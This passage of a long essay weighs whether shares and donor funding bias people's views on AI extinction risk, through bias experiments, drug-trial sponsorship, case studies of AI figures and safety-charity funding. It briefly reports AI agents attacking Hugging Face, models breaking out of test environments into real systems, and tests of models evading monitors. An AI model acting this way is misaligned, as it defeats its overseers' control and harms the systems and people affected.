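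The researchers asked the other pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. That cut the gap to about $4,700, and only 4% failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. If the same is true of people who argue about AI, asking each side for the best evidence against its own position will do more good than accusations of bias.

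Mayraz suggests that the students could have read the file looking for arguments for their own side and later based their guesses on what they remembered. The stake would then have worked through attention rather than wishful thinking. An earlier version of the experiment, from 1995, tested this by telling some participants which side they were on only after they had read the file. Pairs who knew their roles before reading reached fewer settlements.

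Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that version in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still call the replication a success, partly because participants' tendency to weigh legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the entire drop in settlements. A safer reading is that the original experiment probably found the right direction but exaggerated the size of the effect.

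Dario Amodei and Shane Legg studied the danger of AI before they had companies to defend, much like the participants who read the file before learning their roles. But new evidence about AI keeps arriving. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, everyone who owned shares or had a charity to fund already knew which interpretation would suit them.

### What drug trials add

Experiments that last a few weeks can't show what happens to a whole field when interested parties pay for much of its research. Medicine has the longest record of this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had funded them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions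 1.34 times as often.

If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 company-funded trials would. The difference does not have to come from biased judgment, since companies may sponsor the more promising products. The company trials were more likely to report that they had properly concealed from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment, and they were not generally sloppier.

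Picking good drugs can't fully explain why sponsors' products do well in trials. In a 2006 review by Stephan Heres and colleagues, 90% of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other favoured the sponsor's product. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on the sponsor. The three drugs can't all be better than each other. But a sponsor can get this result by testing a competitor's drug at an unsuitable dose, even if every scientist involved reads the data correctly.

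Lundh found that conclusions matched the results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others, which points towards biased interpretation. But this doesn't show whether the scientists believed their conclusions or wrote what the sponsor wanted. Research on AI has the same ambiguity, because a company or a foundation worried about extinction can get honest findings that suit it by choosing the question.

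### What this predicts for an AI shareholder

Extinction would make AI shares worthless, and a serious danger short of that could bring rules that slow sales. A shareholder therefore has reason to hope that the danger is small, just as Mayraz's bakers hoped for cheap wheat. Engelmann's experiments suggest that the threat to her own life would also lead her to underestimate the danger, since people were worst at seeing the pattern that could hurt them. People without shares also want to live, so some wishful thinking about extinction should affect everyone, and owning shares would add to it.

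In Mayraz's theory of wishful thinking, a person's hopes multiply the odds she gives to an event:

odds she believes = odds she would give if she had no preference × a factor that depends on what she has to gain or lose

We can't get that factor for AI from the experiments. If it were one half, a stake would lower someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from 50% to 33%, from 10% to about 5%, or from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. Nobody would notice the last of these changes. A stake should therefore change opinions most among people who are really unsure.

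The same shareholder also has reason to hope that AI will soon be very powerful, because powerful systems bring in more sales. Without shares, she might give superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it did, so her p(doom) for the decade would be 8%. If owning shares raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 10%, her p(doom) falls to 6%. If the first figure rises to 60% but the second falls only to 15%, her p(doom) rises to 9%, even though she now considers superintelligence less dangerous. Researchers who study AI shareholders should therefore ask for the two figures separately.

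None of this gives a shareholder a reason to want extinction to be likely, so the price and pattern experiments do not support the idea that owning shares makes people think it is. The lawsuit experiments support that idea a little, in one situation. A founder who is convinced that a licensing law would protect her company is in much the same position as a plaintiff before a judge, and may overrate the evidence that the law is needed. So may the staff of a charity that depends on public concern, who are in the same position. A chipmaker or start-up investor who expects to lose from the law is more like the defendant, and would be expected to worry too little for the same reason.

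It is much harder to say how strong any of these effects would be. A founder's $20 billion is 200 million times the largest portfolio in the share experiments, but the effect can't grow in proportion. In Israel, $50 in shares changed people's votes almost as much as $100, so an employee with $2 million in shares could be nearly as biased as a founder with $20 billion. Hanlon and colleagues also cite an American trial that paid people $1,000 a month and found no effect on their political attitudes, presumably because the payment didn't depend on anything they might want to be true.

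Other differences suggest a stronger bias than in the laboratory. Uncertainty increased wishful thinking in both Mayraz's and Engelmann's experiments, and few questions are as uncertain as whether AI will cause extinction. Employees hold their shares for years instead of weeks, and work with colleagues who hold them too. Expertise may not protect them, since Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and wage negotiators also show self-serving biases. On the other hand, AI researchers face constant criticism from well-informed opponents, unlike the participants in these experiments.

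Researchers can't pay people for accurate predictions about extinction, but they could pay for accurate answers to nearer questions, such as whether a new model will evade its monitors in a given test. Engelmann's evidence suggests that such payments would help only on questions that people can answer by working harder, which is hardly true of how likely a future superintelligence is to turn on its makers.

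## People who gave up money to warn, and people whose concern faded

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. This came close to an experiment no researcher could run, in which someone is given $2 million in AI shares and then threatened with losing them. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement, wrote in a description reposted by the programmer Simon Willison that even admitting it existed would break it. People who quit a job normally forfeit only the shares they have not yet earned. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested shares "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

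### Kokotajlo's $1.7 million

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 from an AI safety organisation, refused to sign. At his previous job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a p(doom) of 70%, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

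Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and said he was prepared to forfeit all of it. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the sum at about $2 million. He lost none of it. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May 2024 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his equity. *OpenAI exodus*, a list of that spring's resignations, says he gave it up, as he believed he had when he left.

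The shares have probably gained a lot since. A deal in late 2023 was to value OpenAI at $86 billion, and by October 2025 buyers were paying a price that valued it at $500 billion. If Kokotajlo kept his holding and it grew in proportion, it would have been worth about $10 million, before accounting for dilution from newer shares. OpenAI's restructuring that month also removed the cap on what holders could earn, according to the National Law Review.

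The outcome matters less than what he expected when he refused, since OpenAI's assurance came only in May, after he had resigned. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, refusing had an expected cost of $850,000. It is hard to believe that someone would risk most of his family's savings over a danger he had made up.

He may have had other reasons. Readers of an online forum proposed raising money to compensate him, and one argued that nobody who signs such terms should lead an AI safety organisation. Refusing therefore had some value among the people he would look to for his next job, and he now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects. But he told the same readers that he didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI and was a bit scared of media attention. In November 2025, seven months after publishing a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses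 people by the end of 2027, he moved his median date for AGI to the 2030s, although a forecaster whose living depended on alarm would have had good reason to keep the earlier date.

Kokotajlo grew more worried during the two years he was accumulating equity in OpenAI. If the equity made him less inclined to worry, what he saw at the company had a stronger effect.

### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

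Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. That may be right, but most of it would have been pay for work he hadn't done, which everyone who resigns gives up. Suppose Anthropic had granted him $4 million in shares over four years. He could have collected the first six months' worth, $500,000, by waiting two more months, but he would have had to work there for another three and a half years after that to earn the rest.

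Coxon's posts accused both companies, so if investors had taken them seriously, he would have lost money on the shares he kept. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which counts against the explanation that he wanted to hurt Anthropic for OpenAI's benefit. He was worried about what racing would make Anthropic do later. Stanciuc reports that Coxon, who is 27, was leaving the industry and called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

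Fame is another possible reward, but Coxon could hardly have expected more than 100 million views. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that another researcher, Steven Adler, had left OpenAI and publicly called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" in January 2025. He got far less attention. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but poor evidence about how shares change opinions, because the interview gives no estimate of the danger from before he owned any.

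### Were Hinton and Bengio independent?

Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May 2023, after working there for ten years. He wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind while Google was still paying him.

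The amount of money Hinton gave up is unknown and may have been small. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason for retiring. Axios notes that researchers who left Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. So he gave up a much smaller share of his wealth than Kokotajlo stood to lose. His resignation does show that a job can affect what people say without changing what they believe, since he already believed in the danger but thought he could not discuss it freely as an employee.

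Alexander claims that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong for Hinton, who was at Google until the spring of 2023, but closer to the truth for Bengio, who has spent his career at a university. Bengio did become an adviser to Microsoft in 2017, when it bought Maluuba, a Canadian start-up he had been advising. Alexander could have said that neither man was working for a major AI company when he gave his best-known warnings, and his argument would have lost very little. His point is that people with nothing to sell are worried too, and Hinton had left Google by mid-2023.

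### An investor who said no

In an online discussion in 2025, one commenter said they had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first large round, at a valuation of $1 billion, because they did not want to contribute to existential risk. The commenter did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that its founders were likely to be careful enough.

Dario Amodei's 1.4% stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, which valued the whole company at about $1.4 trillion. Each $10,000 invested in that first round would have become $14 million without dilution, or more than $4 million if later share issues had diluted it by two-thirds. Nobody knew this in 2021, and the commenter didn't say how much was on offer.

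Another reader asked for proof that the motive was safety and not doubts about the investment. The commenter pointed to a remark from 2023, two years after the decision but before most of the gains. That is weaker evidence than a record from the time of the decision, and people who miss out on a fortune have a reason to remember their motives as noble.

Jaan Tallinn shared the worry but led that same round. His support for a moratorium in 2023 suggests that he stayed concerned as his stake grew, at least in public. Both investors took extinction seriously but made different decisions, so an outsider can't infer people's p(doom) from their portfolios.

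One participant in the discussion argued that worried people could invest and state their disagreements in public. Another replied that companies exclude critical investors from later rounds, that lobbying for regulation costs an investor money, and that early backing from safety-minded people had helped Anthropic recruit. Tallinn shows that an investor can still speak out, but if the reply is right, few will.

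### Altman before different audiences

Sam Altman has sounded alarmed, reassuring and alarmed again.

| When | What Altman said | His position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015, on his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Ran a start-up investment firm; OpenAI did not yet exist |
| January 2023, in an interview | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Headed OpenAI, without equity |
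| May 2023, to the Senate | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world"; suggested licensing the most capable models | The same |
| May 2025, to the Senate | Requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" | Reporters had counted at least $2.8 billion in outside investments |
| September 2026, in an interview | A 10% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable; capabilities can't go much further without better monitoring and alignment | OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public |

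At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence from 2015 and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. He stated a more serious fear only after Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he hadn't. Two weeks later, Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. His beliefs are unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so he probably spoke differently because his audience was different.

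The bigger change was over regulation, where Altman went in two years from proposing licences to opposing prior approval. OpenAI had become far more valuable by then, but he owned none of it directly, and someone who cared only about money would have asked for shares much sooner. According to a source who spoke to Fortune (2024), he told staff in September 2024 that he was not in line for a huge award of shares, though investors were "pushing hard" for him to have some. A venture capitalist in the same article said that a founder in his position would typically own 7% or more. At the $500 billion valuation, 7% would have been worth $35 billion.

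But his outside investments would gain if AI companies could build freely. He also had reasons unrelated to his own wealth. He wanted his company to win, and in 2025 he was speaking to a Senate and a White House that were more interested in beating China than in licensing. The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Private messages might be, if they showed that he was as worried in 2025 as in 2015.

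The alarm of September 2026 also has two obvious explanations, because Altman had both new evidence and a share sale coming. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps to build its successors, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A member of the New York Assembly told Axios that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Altman's change of tone will be more convincing if OpenAI's lobbying changes too.

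### Musk changed his remedy more than his estimate

Elon Musk guessed in October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and he helped found OpenAI the following year. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, when the founders discussed adding a for-profit company in 2017, he said he needed full control, deserved majority equity and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published this while Musk was suing it for putting profit ahead of safety, so its selection of quotations deserves some suspicion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, a verdict that doesn't show what anyone's motives were.

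He registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, two weeks before the date of the pause letter he signed. When he introduced it that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. By May 2024, investors valued xAI at $24 billion.

Musk's stated p(doom) did not fall as his financial stake in AI grew. He put it at 10% or 20% in March 2024 and at about 20% in February 2025. In August 2024 he also said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, even though the bill would have bound xAI too. By the same test that counts against OpenAI, he took a position against his own financial interest.

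Musk became less willing to act on his estimate by holding back. When xAI released a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Few people who put the chance of annihilation at one in five would consider that a reason to build faster. A survey that asked him only for his p(doom) would not have detected this change.

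### The founders of Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu at first seem to be researchers whose concern faded when they could make money. They worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 they launched the company Mechanize to automate work. Seven months later they published their essay against the case for doom, which begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

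In September 2023, before he started the company, Barnett argued publicly against an indefinite pause on AI, warning that enforcing one could require a dangerous concentration of government power. His employer at the time depended on a donor who took the danger from AI seriously, so any financial influence on his opinions should have pushed them the other way. His history looks like a selection effect, in which someone already unconvinced by the case for stopping AI was free to start a company that speeds it up.

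As with Amodei's early warnings, Barnett's early doubts show that he did not invent his objections to defend his company, though the company may since have made him more confident in them. Barnett and his colleagues base their argument partly on the claim that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Readers can check that claim, and it could make someone without a start-up less worried too.

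### Anthropic's broken promise

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In its new policy, the company says it will delay development if it considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023. Twelve days before dropping the promise, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

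Jared Kaplan said it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while others raced ahead. His colleague Holden Karnofsky had given a similar answer in an interview a few months earlier. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI capable of unlimited harm showed clear signs of malice. In less clear cases, he would ask whether other companies and governments would take a pause as a serious warning or laugh and carry on.

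That is a reasonable argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and made the promise anyway. By 2026, no international agreement had made a lone pause unnecessary, and pausing would have cost far more. Models were also close enough to the danger threshold that the company might have had to keep its promise. People who think the company was sincere and people who think it was swayed by money would both have predicted the decision, so it isn't evidence for either view over the other. It is still the best example of a softened commitment that suited shareholders, and it supports the reassurance-for-profit claim more than anything Amodei has said.

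Amodei became more worried over the same years, while his own stake grew. His company, Anthropic, has also slowed down at times. Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Anthropic has since said it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its 2023 promise was better because outsiders could check whether the company had kept it.

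### Carlsmith's shares

Few people have publicly explained why they took a stake in something they fear. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, did so in November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe. He was joining because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm and the work suited him. He also thought it possible that the company should one day drop out of the AI race, even if its competitors did not.

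A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that someone who evaluates a model's safety should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe.

Carlsmith accepted that shares gave him a conflict of interest. They could bias his judgment, or tempt him to put a shareholder's interests first even when he knew that was worse for the world. Refusing them would remove much of the problem but not all of it, since he might also keep quiet to protect his salary. He weighed this against the good he could do by giving the money away. He also wanted money for security, to help his family, perhaps to raise children, and to pay for his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep asking colleagues and friends about the decision, and give them up if his role or the situation changed.

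He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Companies could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash at the same total value. Otherwise, safety staff could refuse shares on their own, but that would mean a large pay cut and make safety work less attractive to good researchers who also care about money.

An Anthropic employee who already owned shares replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions. He had legally committed half of them to charity, and said he couldn't remember ever thinking about his equity when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job biased him far more. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The lawsuit experiments support this point, since participants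 who learned about self-serving bias expected it only in their opponents.

The employee's best argument was that his colleagues would donate to much the same causes as he would, so even without any shares he would still have 99% of his charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If so, refusing equity would do little to make his judgment less biased. But the argument also implies that everyone at the company who cares about those causes has a conflict of interest, including people who own no shares.

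Others discussed how holding shares would affect an employee's credibility. Inside the company, an employee with shares is more persuasive because he can say that a safety measure will cost him as much as it costs his colleagues. Outsiders will trust someone without shares more, because they struggle to tell which statements help a company's share price.

Carlsmith's case will be more useful in a few years. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%. Both estimates are detailed and public, and he made them before he had Anthropic shares. He also arranged to need the company's approval only for writing about his work there, and said that losing the freedom to write about AI in general would be a strong reason to leave. If his estimate falls, readers can check whether he gives new reasons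 for the change. They will still have to consider whether his colleagues influenced him, because he gained them and the shares at the same time.

### Who gets heard

Histories like Kokotajlo's, Tallinn's and Barnett's are enough to refute the idea that money determines what people think about extinction, but however many we collect, we can't use them to measure how often money sways people. Suppose 100 people at a company are privately worried, and 60 of them stop talking about it because of their shares. Journalists write about the 40 who keep talking, but they would find the same 40 if the other 60 had never been worried.

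People who speak publicly when they leave an AI company are also unlike those who leave quietly. Imagine that 100 people quit and 20 of them fear extinction. If half of the frightened ones speak in public, along with one in forty of the others, the public hears from 12 people. Ten of those 12 are frightened, or five-sixths, compared with a fifth of everyone who left. Someone who resigns because the work was dull, or because the talk of doom seemed silly, doesn't usually attract wide attention. Even among the frightened, some get much more attention than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said the same things before Coxon, with much less effect.

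Contracts can also make concern look less common than it is. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, the reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) quoted Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months, and his description of them as "individually giving up". Most left without protesting publicly, and some may have been barred by contract from doing so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only seven people who had publicly said they were not bound by the company's terms. The rest may have stayed silent because they were content, tired, afraid of losing their shares or forbidden to explain.

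Leaving an AI company can also be profitable. Jan Leike resigned as a head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI in May 2024, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. His colleague Ilya Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025. Both may have been sincere, but neither had to choose between his concern and a financial stake in AI.

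William Saunders, a research engineer on the same team, resigned in February 2024. He announced it online without giving a reason and answered "no comment" when people asked for one, so anyone counting worried former employees that spring would have left him out. In late May OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Less than two weeks later Saunders signed an open letter calling for the right to warn about AI's dangers, and told the New York Times that he had not signed up for putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards.

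## How funding shapes what safety organisations say

William Saunders could speak once OpenAI had released him from a contract. Staff at a safety charity have usually signed no such contract, but they need next year's grant. They may fear extinction as much as ever and still be careful about which company they criticise and what they ask governments to do. Asking for their p(doom) would not reveal this caution, because money would have changed whom they criticise and what they propose, but not how much they fear extinction.

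### How the dependence builds up

Some people who fear extinction from AI invest in the AI company that seems most careful, as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz did with Anthropic. As the company grows, the investors have more to give away, and some of that money goes to organisations that work on the danger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants for a single year, all from Tallinn.

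The head of one of those organisations then has to decide what to publish. Suppose half of her $2 million budget comes from a donor who owns shares in an AI company, and she thinks that attacking the company by name would raise her chance of losing that half from 10% to 30%. The attack would cost her $200,000 in expected income, perhaps enough to pay a researcher. The donor may never have asked for anything, and might even welcome the criticism, but she would have to risk the funding to find out.

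Donors can have the same effect even when every director says exactly what she thinks. People who invest in a careful AI company tend to believe that careful AI companies are useful, so they will probably give to groups that want to improve them. Groups that want to shut these companies down will stay small, and the public will mostly hear from the groups with larger budgets.

Anthropic's share sale could make these sums much bigger. Besides the founders' pledge, the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to the Associated Press. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock-market debut. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give.

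Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, since many of the donors also care about global health and animal welfare. But the field is small. One participant in an online discussion had earlier estimated its total spending at about $400 million a year. If 1% of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety each year, that alone would be $1.1 billion.

Much of the employees' stock is locked up until spring 2027, but a charity that hopes to receive some of it already has a reason to avoid offending the company.

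### Complaints from inside the movement

Risk advocates were making this complaint well before the share sale. In an online discussion when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, one critic accused it of being reluctant to fund anyone who tried to stop the AI companies. The critic cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and friendships between senior people at the two organisations.

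Another participant thought grantees took a slight risk if they told Anthropic to stop, but were safe if they mixed criticism with praise. The participant also thought criticising OpenAI had become acceptable after the foundation's relations with that company broke down. If that is right, friendships influenced which company people felt free to criticise, since OpenAI had not suddenly become more dangerous.

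The same participant said the foundation avoided anyone who seemed strange, right-wing or likely to embarrass its main donor, and blamed this more than the shares. A third person said the foundation had discouraged people from bluntly explaining the danger of extinction to policymakers, and guessed that it would defend this by calling them too inexperienced. That person also thought the foundation's tendency to trust AI companies had led it to steer talent towards testing models and writing voluntary safety policies. Someone else replied that the foundation had only two people making technical safety grants and that there were few exciting projects in the field to fund.

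Each of these explanations would leave advocates of a pause short of money. If Moskovitz's shares were the cause, grants to such advocates should have become easier to get once he and Cari Tuna had given the shares away, whereas the gift should have made no difference if the cause was reputation or a sincere preference for other remedies. Comparing the applications the foundation rejected before and after the gift would help show which explanation is right.

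In 2026 another critic predicted that, within five years, money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety charities' funding and groups that recommended binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit to being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the charities' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first prediction tests only whether charities become dependent. The second comes closer to testing whether dependence changes anything, although growth would be just as slow if donors sincerely thought a halt was hopeless. The critic also considered the objection that thousands of employees will not all want the same thing, and that some may pay for campaigns against their own employer. This objection has some merit, because a charity with 100 equal donors loses only a tenth of its income if it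 offends ten of them, whereas a charity that offends its only donor closes. But if all 100 donors follow the same adviser, the charity is as vulnerable as if it had one.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

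CAIS also made the more specific charges that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and had lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic did drop that promise in February 2026, and it did get California's SB 1047 softened. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company had defended itself against Jacob Coxon's criticism in September by citing the same safety policy and claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

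The heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed, as did Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. They signed just as Anthropic's employees were about to become some of the largest potential donors in the field. Money has not silenced criticism of Anthropic, whatever else it has done to the safety movement. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped to create it.

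How much the signatories risked depends on who pays them. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million to CAIS. Open Philanthropy gave it another $4.03 million in April 2023 and $1.87 million that October, bringing the total to $11.1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) describes the last of these as an "exit grant" to cover about one more year. CAIS attacked Anthropic three years after the exit grant, so it probably had little left to lose from that donor.

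Tallinn's money is a better test, because he still had a fortune in Anthropic shares. The recommended grants in his 2025 round included $289,000 for CAIS, $772,000 for its political arm, $1.6 million for MIRI and $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, whose president, Tristan Harris, also signed. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The leaders of all these organisations denounced Anthropic, the company that had made him a billionaire. But Tallinn had publicly supported a moratorium in 2023, so they may have guessed that he wouldn't mind. If their share of his grants drops sharply over the next few years, that guess was wrong.

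The first published list of signatories included nobody from METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR AI or the Centre for the Governance of AI. These groups mostly test AI models, study how to control them or advise on policy, and had not campaigned for a halt as PauseAI and MIRI had. Groups on both sides of this divide were taking Tallinn's money: his round recommended $548,000 for METR, $919,000 for FAR AI and $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their absence from the list therefore does not show that donors had bought their silence.

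Access may matter more than funding. A group that tests unreleased models can't do its work if the company shuts it out, so it has a reason to be tactful even if none of its money comes from that company. Its staff may also disagree with a statement that singles out one of several companies in the same race. Or they may avoid signing any such statement, because people would stop trusting their test results if they joined a campaign against the company they were testing.

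Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that strict rules could restrict. Both could gain if Anthropic lost customers or influence. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, since 2023, but he has little to gain financially from the role because he receives a salary of one dollar and no shares.

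The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also somewhat understated its own role. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined" the coalition, but six days later it acknowledged in its newsletter that it had led the coalition. CAIS had not hidden this, since the contact addresses on the statement's website were its own. But an organisation that accuses another of misleading branding should be clear about who is behind the criticism.

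### Company money in universities

Companies were funding academic research on AI long before Anthropic's staff became rich. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research. By 1986 the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million and funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the work was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The council could shape the research by choosing the questions, without needing anyone to falsify a result. The people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and steered scientists towards the basic biology of cancer.

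To see how much similar influence technology companies might have, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to any of 14 companies. These included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Element AI, the start-up Yoshua Bengio co-founded.

| Professors | Kind of tie | Number with a tie | Share of those whose ties were known | Share of all |
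|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | Company grant or award | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| All 267 | Grant, award, funding as a student, or a job | 125 | 84% | 47% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Company grant or award | 19 | 58% | 39% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Grant, award, funding as a student, or a job | 32 | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, whose websites gave too little information. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share was 65%, and if all of them did, it was 98%. A single internship counts as a tie, even if it was a decade ago. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 58% of those with known funding had received a company grant or award, the same as among the ethics researchers. So companies don't appear to have singled out people who study AI's harms for funding.

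Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI and society in the journals Nature and Science had at least one author with such a tie. They did not measure whether funded researchers reached different conclusions, and they stress that they can't prove companies intended to influence academics. Tobacco companies' intentions became known only when courts forced them to release their documents. The four universities are also among the richest in the world, and companies may well take less interest in other universities.

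Bosten and Kleinberg's study of language research covers far more papers, but it counts a paper as conflicted only if it lists a company affiliation. Companies wrote fewer than 3% of the papers by themselves, and their staff wrote the other conflicted papers with academics. The conflicted share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022.

In that study, a professor who lists only her university counts as independent even if she holds shares in an AI company or consults for one. The field's main professional association did not require authors to declare such interests, though many of the same authors had to declare them when they wrote for journals. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a box for declaring them to the submission form.

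Authors sometimes leave out ties that matter. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted costly rules. Five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together AI. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Here the researchers with undisclosed interests were arguing that governments should wait. All three critics later signed the statement against Anthropic, so they have objected to misleading presentation by both sides.

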